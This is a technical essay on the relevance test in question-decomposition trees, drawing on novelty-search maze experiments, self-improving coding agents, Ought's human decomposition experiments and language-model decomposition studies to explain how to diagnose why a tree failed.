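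Looking a little further ahead can still help. Nelson and his co-authors describe a game in which a player identifies one of eight cartoon monsters by asking yes-or-no questions about its features. Asking about shape divides the monsters four and four, which gives the most information of any first question, while asking about colour divides them three and five. But a player who starts with shape needs 3.25 questions on average, compared with 3.125 for one who starts with colour, because the questions available after shape divide the remaining monsters badly. A player who considers the information gained from two questions, instead of only the first, can discover that colour is the better start.

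They also generated about a million random versions of the game. Choosing the most informative question at each step always gave the best start when there were fewer than eight items. With 18 items and features that tended to occur together, it gave a worse start up to 10% of the time. They stopped at 18 because each extra item roughly doubled the computation, but they expect the results to be worse in larger games.

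People don't seem to plan this way without help. In *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, Meder, Nelson and colleagues (2019) tested 151 children and 101 adults on a guessing game where finding the best first question required planning ahead. Both groups mostly chose the question that looked best for the next step. That was a sensible way to save effort, since nobody can think through every sequence of actions and outcomes, as Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues point out in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. They found that people adapt how they plan to the circumstances.

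The guessing game suggests that some of the short-sightedness critics attribute to the relevance test would remain without it, because human workers who are free to ask anything may still ask whatever looks most useful next. But the game is only an analogy for work in a question tree, and language models may plan differently.

### Practice and unforeseen finds

When facts are useful only in combination, someone could at least list the candidates and calculate what each combination is worth. Two other kinds of useful question can't be evaluated even this way.

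The relevance test rejects subquestions that serve as practice. Ought gives the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. Doing the earlier exercises helps by changing the person who does them. Their answers are often in the back of the book, so learning them has no value, and they rule out no answers to the later problem. Similarly, someone may abandon a puzzle in frustration and solve it the next morning in the shower. The previous day's failed attempts probably helped, but a record of them would contain no answer worth passing on.

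The stated-route test might accept an exercise, since a worker could write that it would teach her a technique. That wouldn't solve the problem in a tree of isolated workspaces, because the worker who does the exercise finishes after 15 minutes and someone else gets the hard problem. A written answer can pass on a worked example or a named technique, but it may not pass on the skill of recognising when to use the technique. The division of labour is therefore a bigger obstacle to practice than the relevance test.

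Ought suggested starting by having workers translate the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit representations of what each statement means. Later workers could then ask whether one statement implies another. This replaces learning with a much longer written process, which Ought accepted because it planned to distil the results. Distillation may also provide some practice, since the model works up from easy questions to harder ones.

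Some discoveries also have uses that nobody could have stated beforehand. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before cryptographers in the 1970s used the difficulty of factoring large numbers to protect messages. Nobody in 1800 could have completed the sentence "If factoring turns out to be hard, I would change the cipher, because...", so a relevance test tied to secret communication would have rejected centuries of number theory.

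A defender of the test has a good reply to this example. By the 1970s, a cryptographer looking for a new kind of cipher could ask for a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and from there could ask about factoring. Both questions pass the stated-route test. The earlier work was valuable because it already existed when somebody needed it, and starting from nothing would have taken far longer. But the reply depends on the cryptographer thinking to look at prime numbers even if nobody had studied them, and whether that would have happened is hard to establish either way.

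The question about the repeatedly repaired street in the transit example is a milder case, because its use was unforeseeable only to someone who saw a single workspace. Showing the root question to more workers, or giving them a summary of the other branches, might be enough to keep a question like this from being rejected, but it wouldn't help with a question whose use nobody can state.

### The objection, premise by premise

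The objection that question trees miss stepping stones can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Workers ask only questions that pass the relevance test.
2. Some solution to the root question needs a result that no worker can yet connect to the root.
3. No worker already knows that result.
4. No permitted question yields it as a by-product.

If all four hold, the tree will not find that solution. But the root question may have another good answer that doesn't need the missing result. Two transit planners, for example, can recommend the same design for different reasons. To show that the tree fails, a critic has to show that every adequate solution needs something the workers will not obtain.

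The first premise holds well for a numerical threshold enforced by software, but less well for a line in a prompt, since a model may ignore the line or invent a route to satisfy it. Workers also apply the test one level at a time, so a branch can drift away from the root, as the chain about fault records did, and find something useful by accident. A local test therefore permits more exploration than the premise suggests, though relying on such accidents would be a poor plan.

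The second premise must hold for as long as the tree is running. A worker who cannot connect the train floors to anything today may learn about the platforms from another answer, which makes the connection obvious. She can also ask what approach to take, and the reply may supply the missing rule. The premise therefore fails when the connection is just beyond one worker's knowledge. It is strongest when seeing the connection requires a concept that no one has yet formed, because asking for advice can produce that concept only if the workers giving the advice can form it themselves.

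Broadly trained language models are the most serious challenge to the third premise. Their training text includes much of what people have discovered, often for reasons unrelated to the question at hand. Such a model can suggest factoring without first exploring number theory, because mathematicians have already explored it and written down what they found. A model trained on textbooks and their solutions may also have acquired the concepts that Ought's reader learned by doing the exercises, and every copy of it in the tree would then have them from the start.

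This reply works much better for published and general knowledge than for local facts. A training set probably doesn't include the reason a particular street keeps sinking, and it can't contain a result that nobody has found. A model may also fail to recall something it knows when it would be useful. For example, it may have learned about both train floors and platform heights but not connect them in a workspace that mentions only one.

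Relying on trained knowledge has drawbacks too. Ought wanted trees that could eventually exceed human ability, and argued that such trees could not rely on most of what their human workers knew. Its example was judging whether two sentences contradict each other. A worker can do this at a glance in a language she speaks, but that doesn't help the tree with a language that none of its workers speaks. A worker's existing knowledge also enters the tree without a record of where it came from. The tree was built in large part so that an overseer could inspect the work behind an answer, but if a model supplies the crucial intermediate step from memory, the overseer sees only the suggestion.

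The fourth premise is doubtful in most real investigations because work on one question can produce findings relevant to another. Someone who surveys the ground to estimate the cost of a tunnel will notice if the ground is sinking, even if no one asked about street repairs. Broad questions with a clear purpose can also produce such findings. For example, the transit decomposition in the first section includes a search for risks in each design, which easily passes the stated-route test and may uncover almost any kind of problem.

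However, what a worker notices helps the tree only if she reports it. The worker studying the city's debts may read about the three street repairs while looking for interest rates, but if her instructions are to return one interest rate, what she read about the repairs is lost when her workspace closes. A tree with terse answers therefore satisfies the premise more often than one in which workers add a line about anything odd or attach a pointer to the accounts. Adding a line or pointer takes little effort and doesn't change which questions workers may ask, but it gives the worker above more to read, and Kang and Li's results with irrelevant passages suggest that this can do harm.

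### Out of reach, or only more expensive

Critics and defenders of question trees can easily misunderstand each other here, because a tree that cannot find something needs a different remedy from one that only takes longer to find it. In the monster game, the player who chooses one step at a time still identifies the monster and needs only 4% more questions. Nelson and his co-authors cite a proof that for games of this kind the number of questions can never increase by more than a factor of ln *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of items. For 100 items the factor is about 5.6, which could be a serious waste, though the player would still identify the right item.

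That guarantee depends on the player asking questions until she has the answer. A worker who uses the one-step value test stops when no single question is worth its cost. At the platform she stops immediately and never gets the answer, which would have cost only 0.10. The problem comes from using the relevance measure as a threshold. If she used it only to rank her questions, and had to spend a fixed budget, she would ask about X and Y in some order, provided both were on her list and the budget covered them.

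Using the question budget anyway isn't worthwhile if the list of candidate facts is long. Suppose there are 100 facts, the worker doesn't know which two matter, and she asks about them in random order. She will need about 67 questions on average to find both, assuming she recognises the pair as soon as she has it, which is generous for someone who doesn't know the rule. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, that totals about 3.4 for a gain of 0.5. The search would break even only if the penalty were below about 0.007 per question. At 0.05, she could find the answer by asking, but a sensible worker would still guess.

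If a distilled model could answer each question for a tenth of the price, the same blind search would cost about 0.34 and leave a net gain of 0.16. The relevance test would still reject every question, because each one has zero value alone, which is less than any price. Making answers cheaper therefore doesn't produce this gain unless the designer also changes the test.

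## Judging whether a problem needs off-goal steps: evidence from search experiments

Loosening the relevance test also has a drawback, because workers will then use budget on questions that lead nowhere. A designer would therefore like to know in advance whether a problem's solution depends on results that no worker can yet connect to the root question. If it doesn't, a strict test will exclude little that is useful.

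No known experiment on question trees changes only the relevance test. The closest evidence comes by analogy from experiments in which a program makes many attempts at a problem and researchers vary the rule for choosing which attempts to build on.

### Two mazes and three ways of scoring

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that together show the direction of the exit, but it has no view of the whole maze. The program lets each network drive for a fixed time, then copies the highest-scoring networks with small random changes. It searches for a way of driving that reaches the exit rather than a route on a map.

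They ran the program with three different scores:

- **Closeness.** The score is *b* − *d*, where *d* is the distance from the robot's final position to the exit and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive.
- **Novelty.** The score is ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* robots that finished nearest to robot *x* and dist is the squared distance between two final positions. The program looks for these neighbours among the current robots and in an archive of earlier robots that finished somewhere unusual at the time.
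- **Random.** The score has nothing to do with what the robot did.

The novelty score does not depend on the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop. The comparison is fair because closeness and novelty both depend only on where robots finish, and the rest of the program is the same for both.

Each score had 40 runs in each maze, with up to 250,000 test drives per run:

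| Score | Medium maze: runs solved | Average test drives | Hard maze: runs solved | Average test drives when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | Not given |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Random | 21 | Not given | 4 | Not given |

(A later passage in the paper gives closeness four successes in the hard maze instead of three.)

Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the exit. In the medium maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the exit was slow but solved the maze in every run, while random scoring solved it in about half. In the hard maze, where a robot must go much farther from the exit before reaching it, scoring by closeness was no better than random. The goal and the scoring formula were the same in both mazes, so a designer can't tell from the goal alone whether a measure of progress will work.

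### Why distance to the exit misleads

Suppose one robot drives into a dead end and finishes 40 units from the exit, with a wall in between. Another robot takes the correct route, which first leads away from the exit, and finishes 90 units from it. The program ranks the robot in the dead end higher because it is closer to the exit, so it makes more copies of that robot, and most of them finish in the dead end too. A copy that backs out moves farther from the exit and scores worse than its parent, so the program drops it. More test drives don't help because the program ranks them all the same way. In the experiment, little changed after the first 75,000 drives.

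The first robot to finish in the dead end gets a high novelty score, but that advantage fades as other robots finish nearby. With *k* = 3, a robot in the dead end whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, while a robot on the correct route whose nearest neighbours are 50, 51 and 52 units away scores about 2,602. The program therefore copies the robot on the correct route, even though it finished farther from the exit. Once that robot's descendants have filled their part of the corridor, the easiest way to score well is to get farther along.

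The archive matters because the robots in the dead end eventually die out. Without a record of them, finishing there would count as novel again, and the search could keep returning to the dead end. The record can be incomplete. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, after an average of 38,324 test drives.

These mazes are deceptive by design, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is. Lehman and Stanley also tried a more ordinary problem, making a two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, the robots evolved for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average and those evolved for distance walked 2.88 metres. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance produced a gait of fewer than four steps, because a robot that lunges and falls travels farther than one just beginning to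 move its legs rhythmically. The gap is much smaller than in the hard maze, but it appeared in a problem that was not designed to be deceptive.

### Too many ways to be different

Novelty helped in the mazes partly because the walls limited where a robot could finish. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2, not a significant difference. A robot could now finish somewhere new just by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about getting around walls.

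Lengthening the description of behaviour, however, didn't significantly slow novelty search in the enclosed maze, even when the description recorded the robot's position 200 times during the drive and so contained 400 numbers instead of two. The results were worse when the description didn't distinguish useful behaviour from useless behaviour. When the novelty score compared robots only by how far they finished from the exit, the program solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of a wall could be equally far from the exit, so one that had found the correct route might look like a repeat of one in a dead end.

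In *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017) found that novelty search can lose its advantage as the number of dimensions grows. In one of their artificial problems, only a small region gave meaningful scores and everything outside it was noise. With 10 dimensions, novelty search reached an average best score of 2.85, compared with 2.71 for a search that followed the score directly. With 30 dimensions, novelty search reached only 2.68, while the direct search stayed at 2.71.

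### Combining novelty with a goal

Meyerson and Miikkulainen show that a compromise that rewards both novelty and progress can discard the unusual results it is meant to protect. In their example, four candidates lie at positions 0, 10, 11 and 21 on a line, with quality scores of 0, 11, 10 and 0, and the program must drop one. Three established methods all drop the candidate at 11, which is almost a duplicate of its neighbour. But if the last candidate moves from 21 to 22, all three instead drop the candidate at 0, the only one at that end, and the collection covers 12 units of the line when it could have covered 22.

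Their remedy lets one candidate replace another only if its advantage in quality is at least as large as the difference in behaviour between the two, on a suitable scale. A much better candidate can replace a similar one but not a very different one. Their method also reserves half the places for candidates chosen by novelty alone.

The new method was tested on a problem with a series of regions. Each region offers two steps that the program has to combine to reach the next region, and a third step that scores higher but leads nowhere. The average best score was 22.4 for the new method, 6.5 for novelty and 2.6 for quality alone. When one dimension of behaviour was stretched a hundredfold, the new method fell to 9.6, about the same as novelty at 9.4, although a version that adjusted its own scale reached 15.7. Each average comes from ten runs, on problems built to contain stepping stones.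 The results show that a program can use novelty and a goal together, and that how well it does depends on how it measures difference.

People can also combine novelty search with search toward a goal. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, took the idea from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by selecting ones they like. A person looks at 12 robots' paths through the maze, selects promising ones, and asks the program for ordinary offspring, novel descendants, or descendants closer to the exit. Six people familiar with the technique each did five runs per maze.

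In the hard maze, people guiding the search needed 7,481 test drives on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. Searching only by closeness to the exit solved just four of 30 runs. People made 32 choices in a typical run, asking for novelty in 59% of them and progress towards the exit in 12%. They therefore mostly used the program to show them possibilities, then decided which to pursue.

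The people had an advantage because they could see the maze from above. To find out how much that explained, Woolley and Stanley ran an automatic search that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. Knowing the route removed the deception, but the search still took 26,954 test drives on average, far more than the people needed. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed subtler things, such as a robot making unnecessary loops. Still, a worker in an isolated workspace lacks such an overview, and nobody has shown that the benefit would be as large with a poorer one.

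### Coding agents that build on weaker ancestors

The robots' networks changed at random, but a language model can read about a failure and propose an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping weaker versions still helps when changes are proposed this way. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each round, a model reads the record of a task that an agent failed and suggests a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Unlike the archive in the mazes, this one supplies working agents for the system to build on.

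After 80 rounds, they compared three ways of choosing which agent to modify next. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Agent chosen for modification | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
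| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any agent in the archive, by a weighted draw | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The comparison with building only on the latest agent exaggerates the value of weak ancestors, because without an archive one bad change damages everything that follows. The comparison with building only on the best agent is more informative, and in it, access to the rest of the archive added 10.3 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that always built on the best agent might have missed that lineage.

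The weighted draw favors agents that perform well and have few descendants. An agent's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) divided by 1 + *n*, where α is the proportion of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such descendants gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Success is measured by benchmark score throughout, so this is evidence for taking indirect routes to a measurable goal, not for exploring without one.

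The evidence is also thin. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from 50 tasks, so a difference of 8 points is four tasks. Zhang and her co-authors repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats of the alternatives. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents modified themselves using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models.

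Later work has kept the archive. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agents rewrite the procedure for improving themselves, and report little or no progress without open-ended exploration. Their experiments used fixed tasks and fixed evaluation methods. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by a measure of the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), where language models improve programs, choosing parent programs by a weighted draw worked better than always starting from the best program, and always starting from the original program worked worst.

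Two other papers give reasons for doubt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems of this kind with two simple alternatives. In searches for better mathematical bounds, all the methods did about equally well when they searched the same set of possible programs, and enlarging that set helped more than changing the method. In agent design, noisy scoring led every automated search to choose designs that did worse than a simple majority vote. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling, where a model makes each attempt without building on earlier ones, can often match evolutionary search while processing far less text.

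The disagreement makes some sense if a language model can make in one attempt a change that would otherwise take hundreds of small random steps, because the model would then rely less on stepping stones. Whether a problem is deceptive in practice may therefore depend on the models working on it as well as on the problem, and a tree may need fewer exploratory subquestions as its models improve.

### How far a subquestion resembles a test drive

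| Feature | Robot in a maze | Subquestion in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | A fraction of a second of simulation | Up to 15 minutes of a person's time, or one or more calls to a model |
| Measure of difference | Distance between final positions | No agreed measure |
| Reuse of a result | Copies inherit the whole way of driving | Another worker must receive the answer and understand it |
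| Ability to reason ahead | None, since changes are random | A worker can think about what an answer would be good for |

The most obvious obstacle to copying novelty search is the time it would take. Woolley and Stanley's timings for the hard maze work out at about 24 test drives a second. Novelty search needed 35,109 test drives in the original experiment, and the same number of 15-minute workspaces would take a year of work around the clock. A model would be much faster, but it still wouldn't be sensible to open tens of thousands of workspaces on the chance that one proved useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed only 80 new agents, probably because it used a model to plan each change before making it.

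A more serious problem is that there is no measure of how different two questions are. The set of possible questions is like the maze without its outer walls, because a worker can always ask a new but useless question. Judging novelty by wording wouldn't solve this, because "What colour are the seats?" and "How high are the train floors?" would both count as new if nobody had asked about the trains. Rewarding workers just for asking something different would probably fill the tree with trivial questions.

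Reuse is harder to compare. A robot's descendants inherit everything useful about it, even if nobody knows what that is, while a worker's written answer passes on only what she put into words, as with the practice exercises in a textbook. But any number of workers can use the same answer, even in otherwise unrelated branches, whereas a way of driving is useful only for driving.

The ability to reason ahead supports the relevance test, since a worker who understands why a detour is necessary can explain it, as with the finger trap. But she judges a subquestion before anyone has answered it, so no one can tell from the record when she has wrongly rejected one.

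The lesson that applies best to question decomposition is that a reasonable-looking measure of progress can be worthless, and that a larger budget doesn't help when it is. The case for keeping results that aren't currently the best also applies, but less strongly, because it rests on a few runs of coding agents that could check their progress against a benchmark. The success rates in the mazes don't indicate how many exploratory subquestions a tree should include.

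### Signs that a problem is deceptive

Before loosening the relevance test, a designer can run several small trees on the same root question, each with a different first split, and compare where they stop making progress. If most of the trees reach the same partial answer and can't improve on it, even though their workers have budget left and applied the test correctly, the problem may be deceptive. In the mazes, robots chosen for closeness to the goal similarly crowded into the same dead ends. If the trees get stuck in different places, mistakes or a lack of skill are more likely explanations.

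When trees all get stuck in the same place, that only hints that the problem needs off-goal steps, because every tree may lack the same skill or document. Lehman and Stanley used random scoring as a useful check, and a designer can do something similar by giving one small tree the same budget and having it pick at random from the subquestions its workers think of. If that tree does as well as the others, the relevance test isn't helping much on this problem.

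Someone can also take solved problems of a similar kind, work backwards from each answer, and ask whether a worker at the time could have written down a use for each step. Steps that fail this check, or that made the answer look worse for a while, are evidence of deception. A step's use is easy to see in hindsight, so the person judging the steps should not know how the problem was solved.

An ambitious goal gives more reason than a modest one to suspect that a problem needs off-goal steps. Lehman and Stanley argue in another paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of closeness to it reveals about how to get there. Inventing a new form of transit is ambitious, while comparing two existing transit designs is modest, because planners have made such comparisons before and know roughly what they involve.

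A problem is probably not deceptive if the answers keep improving as the budget grows. Directed search took three times as long as novelty search in the medium maze, but it always reached the goal, and a designer might accept the delay in return for simpler rules. It is also a good sign if fresh attempts do as well as long chains of refinement, since the problem then has little need for stepping stones. If someone can name the intermediate steps, as Woolley and Stanley did with their waypoints, the designer can add them to the tree as ordinary subquestions and keep the strict test.

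Sometimes directed search and exploration both fail. In the maze without its outer walls, searching by closeness to the goal failed in 98 of 100 runs, and a designer who switched to novelty because of that result would still have failed in 95 of 100.

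## Finding out why a question tree failed

A question tree can fail even when workers ask all the right questions, because they lack the background to answer them, make mistakes, or combine the answers badly. In those cases, loosening the relevance test would use up budget without fixing anything. Ought ran into most of these problems in 2018, when it tried factored cognition with people.

### Ninety seconds per workspace

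Mosaic was a web application for running question trees with human workers. Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with it, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. All but the last session had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

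A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The sessions were too short, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could enter and leave a workspace, for example to 400 characters. Participants also hadn't settled some basic rules, such as whether a worker should spend her branch's whole budget or return what she couldn't use.

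No formal relevance test prevented participants from asking exploratory questions. Ought had dropped its early restrictions and let them try anything Mosaic allowed to solve the overall question. But someone with 90 seconds has little reason to ask a question with no obvious use, so the time limit alone may have discouraged exploration.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that a tree could clearly handle, leaving the more doubtful ones to ordinary workers. Having an oracle answer one branch also helps diagnose failures, because it shows how the rest of the tree would perform if that branch worked perfectly.

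### Forty-one players and one bad line

In Relay, Ought's other experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. Each player left notes and code for the next. They solved four of 40 problems, each of which would have taken one of them about 20 to 90 minutes alone. Ought reported 98 participants and about 47 hours of work, while a later account gives 103 participants and 48 hours.

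The 10% success rate makes Relay look worse than it was. Fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns, so players spent at most 40 minutes on each. Another problem counted as unsolved even though the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one line of the program mishandled the first digit of a number. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player would have had to understand a large program in ten minutes. Other players opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. Players got further when someone had left them a task they could do without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast check for prime numbers.

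Ought also pointed out that some players couldn't have solved these problems alone, which makes it hard to say whether dividing up the work caused the failures. Neither experiment varied the relevance test, so the results don't show how many more problems people would have solved under a looser or stricter one. Relay didn't have a question tree, since its players worked in sequence and started from the original problem. Ought called the experiments "exploratory" and hesitated to draw conclusions from them. They are most useful as a source of ordinary explanations to rule out before blaming the relevance test.

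Ought's later experiments don't fill the gap. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a move from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of other people's work. In an experiment reported by Ought (2020), short arguments about film reviews were judged by participants, each of whom saw only one step. Evaluations without the intermediate steps told true claims from false ones no better than chance, while those with one or two levels of steps did better. That is encouraging for checking question trees, but participants received the arguments ready-made, so they had no chance to overlook a question.

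### How language models do when questions are split

Models make it much easier to test what happens when workers can't see the whole problem. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model could reason step by step, write and answer subquestions in one continuous text, or use factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate context, as a worker in a tree would.

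| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after someone corrupted a step |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% |

The last column is one measure of faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects what the model relied on. If a model gives the same answer after someone puts a mistake into its reasoning, it probably wasn't using that reasoning. Separate contexts therefore made the written reasoning more trustworthy, but accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points. Writing subquestions alone lowered it by only 0.4 points. The other 3.8 points were lost when the model had to answer the subquestions separately, which suggests that missing context caused most of the drop, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

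The transcripts fit that explanation. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more background, got no useful reply, and repeated it. In a tree, this could easily look like a missing question, even though the model had identified the right thing to ask.

More recent experiments show that isolation can also help. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) used one model to write subquestions and others to search for the answers, each seeing only its own subquestion. On 3,869 questions that mostly required several facts, this arrangement beat a single model doing everything in one context by 4.5 to 8.6 points. The single model had to keep every passage it retrieved in its context, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model wasn't searching documents. Isolation probably helps when there is a lot of material to keep out of a model's context.

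Cai and colleagues then varied the strength of one role at a time. With the weakest searcher, replacing the weakest question-writer with the strongest raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. With the strongest question-writer, replacing the weakest searcher with the strongest raised it only from 39.2% to 41.8%. The same separate model wrote the final answers in every run.

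This is good evidence that the choice of subquestions matters, but not that the relevance test is at fault. One question asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The weaker model wrote a subquestion about his mother instead of his father. The searcher answered it correctly, but the final answer was wrong. A worker who made this mistake could have sincerely written down a use for her question, and a looser test wouldn't have replaced it with the right one. The question-writing model also read the replies and decided when to stop, so some of the 11-point gain may have come from doing those jobs better.

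A relevance test can reject only subquestions that have already been proposed. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) comes closest to separating failures to propose good subquestions from failures to select them. In programming by example, a system has to find a program that turns sample inputs into the matching outputs. The paper compared two methods of proposing intermediate goals, one of which took account of what the program-writing component could do. To check whether poor selection explained the difference between the methods, the researchers picked the reference set of goals whenever it was among the candidates. This raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points for both methods, and the weaker method with this help still did worse than the stronger one without it. The difference therefore came mainly from the candidates each method proposed. However, the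 reference goals weren't always the best ones for the program-writing component, so better selection might have raised accuracy more.

### Research agents that gave up early

Those questions had known answers and fairly short solutions. Stepping stones matter more in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could delegate work to other agents, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and clearly rejected both.

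The agents' narrow choice of questions was part of the problem, but it came late. The reviewers found that they and the agents had started with similar ideas, but the agents dropped theirs after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and spent the rest of its time arguing that no solution of that kind existed. According to one reviewer, an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

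No rule prevented the agents from asking broader questions. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, although another agent could waive this. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents could also have started a new agent with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. So permission and budget to explore may not be enough to get agents to ask broader questions.

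Exploring more widely wasn't enough either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and had little of its $3,000 budget left to develop the one it chose. The money ran out in just over two days, and the resulting paper had many of the same faults.

In a question tree, the closest equivalent to the first two failures is an unreliable answer that closes a branch. A worker asks a good question, gets "no" from a test too small to show anything, and nobody asks again. The relevance test worked in this case, and the designer should require better evidence before workers abandon an idea. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the underlying fault a lack of creativity, poor judgement or something else. They studied only two research questions, and their reviewers knew that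 an AI had written the papers.

### What to check first

Several of these faults can look like a missing question, so it makes sense to check for them first. Most of the checks don't require anyone to know what the missing question was. A designer can rerun part of the failed tree with one thing changed:

| Order | Possible cause | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost context | Show the same worker the root question and the notes from the workspaces above |
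| 2 | Weak workers | Give the subquestion to a stronger worker, or allow much more time |
| 3 | Errors passed on | Correct the first wrong answer and rerun everything that depended on it |
| 4 | Poor recombination | Supply correct answers to all the subquestions, then try a stronger worker to combine them |
| 5 | Missing questions | Insert a result that no worker asked for |

Lost context is the first cause to look for because it is easy to check and can make a good worker look weak. A worker who receives "How high are the platforms?" without being told which transit design it concerns may give the height for the wrong design, and replacing her with a stronger worker wouldn't help.

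If she has enough context and still can't answer, she may not know the subject, and splitting her question further may not help. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gives examples where splitting a question helped a model answer it and others where splitting did harm. As the title indicates, splitting doesn't supply facts that the model lacks.

A wrong answer low in the tree can spoil everything above it, as the bug in Relay did. Omissions also accumulate. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) describes a two-stage system that first summarises a user's interactions with a computer and then works out what the user wanted. The first stage lost 16% of the relevant facts and the second lost 18% of the rest, so about 69% survived. If each level of a tree lost 17%, fewer than half of the facts found at the bottom would reach the worker at the top after four levels.

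The worker may have the right facts and still combine them wrongly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on questions that require two facts in sequence. In up to 18% of cases, models answered both subquestions correctly but got the whole question wrong. In *PRoH* (2025), a system that plans subquestions and searches a network of facts, the step that wrote the final answer accounted for 43% of errors and planning for 33%.

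Those proportions don't carry over to other systems. Cai and colleagues gained most by improving the model that wrote the subquestions, while in *PRoH* more errors arose at the end. A designer therefore needs to examine failures from her own tree and keep looking after she finds the first fault. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts failures into errors in breaking down a task, solving its parts and summarising the result, and gives a different remedy for each. The researchers tested the remedies separately and in combination, because the errors often occur together.

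### Inserting the missing result

If the first four checks don't explain the failure, the designer can insert the result she thinks was missing, which might come from a known solution or an expert. She places it in a workspace as if a subquestion had returned it, then reruns the tree from that point with the same remaining budget.

In the transit example, the designer could insert "The city has repaired this street three times in ten years" into the workspace of the worker estimating tunnel costs. She shouldn't write "The ground is sinking, so the tunnel will cost more", because that would do the worker's reasoning. Even the neutral version is a hint, since it draws attention to one fact among thousands, so she can insert a true but useless fact about the city in another rerun as a control. She should also rerun the tree with nothing inserted, because workers don't behave identically each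 time. If the tree normally succeeds once in ten runs and the inserted fact makes no difference, the chance of three successes in three runs is one in a thousand.

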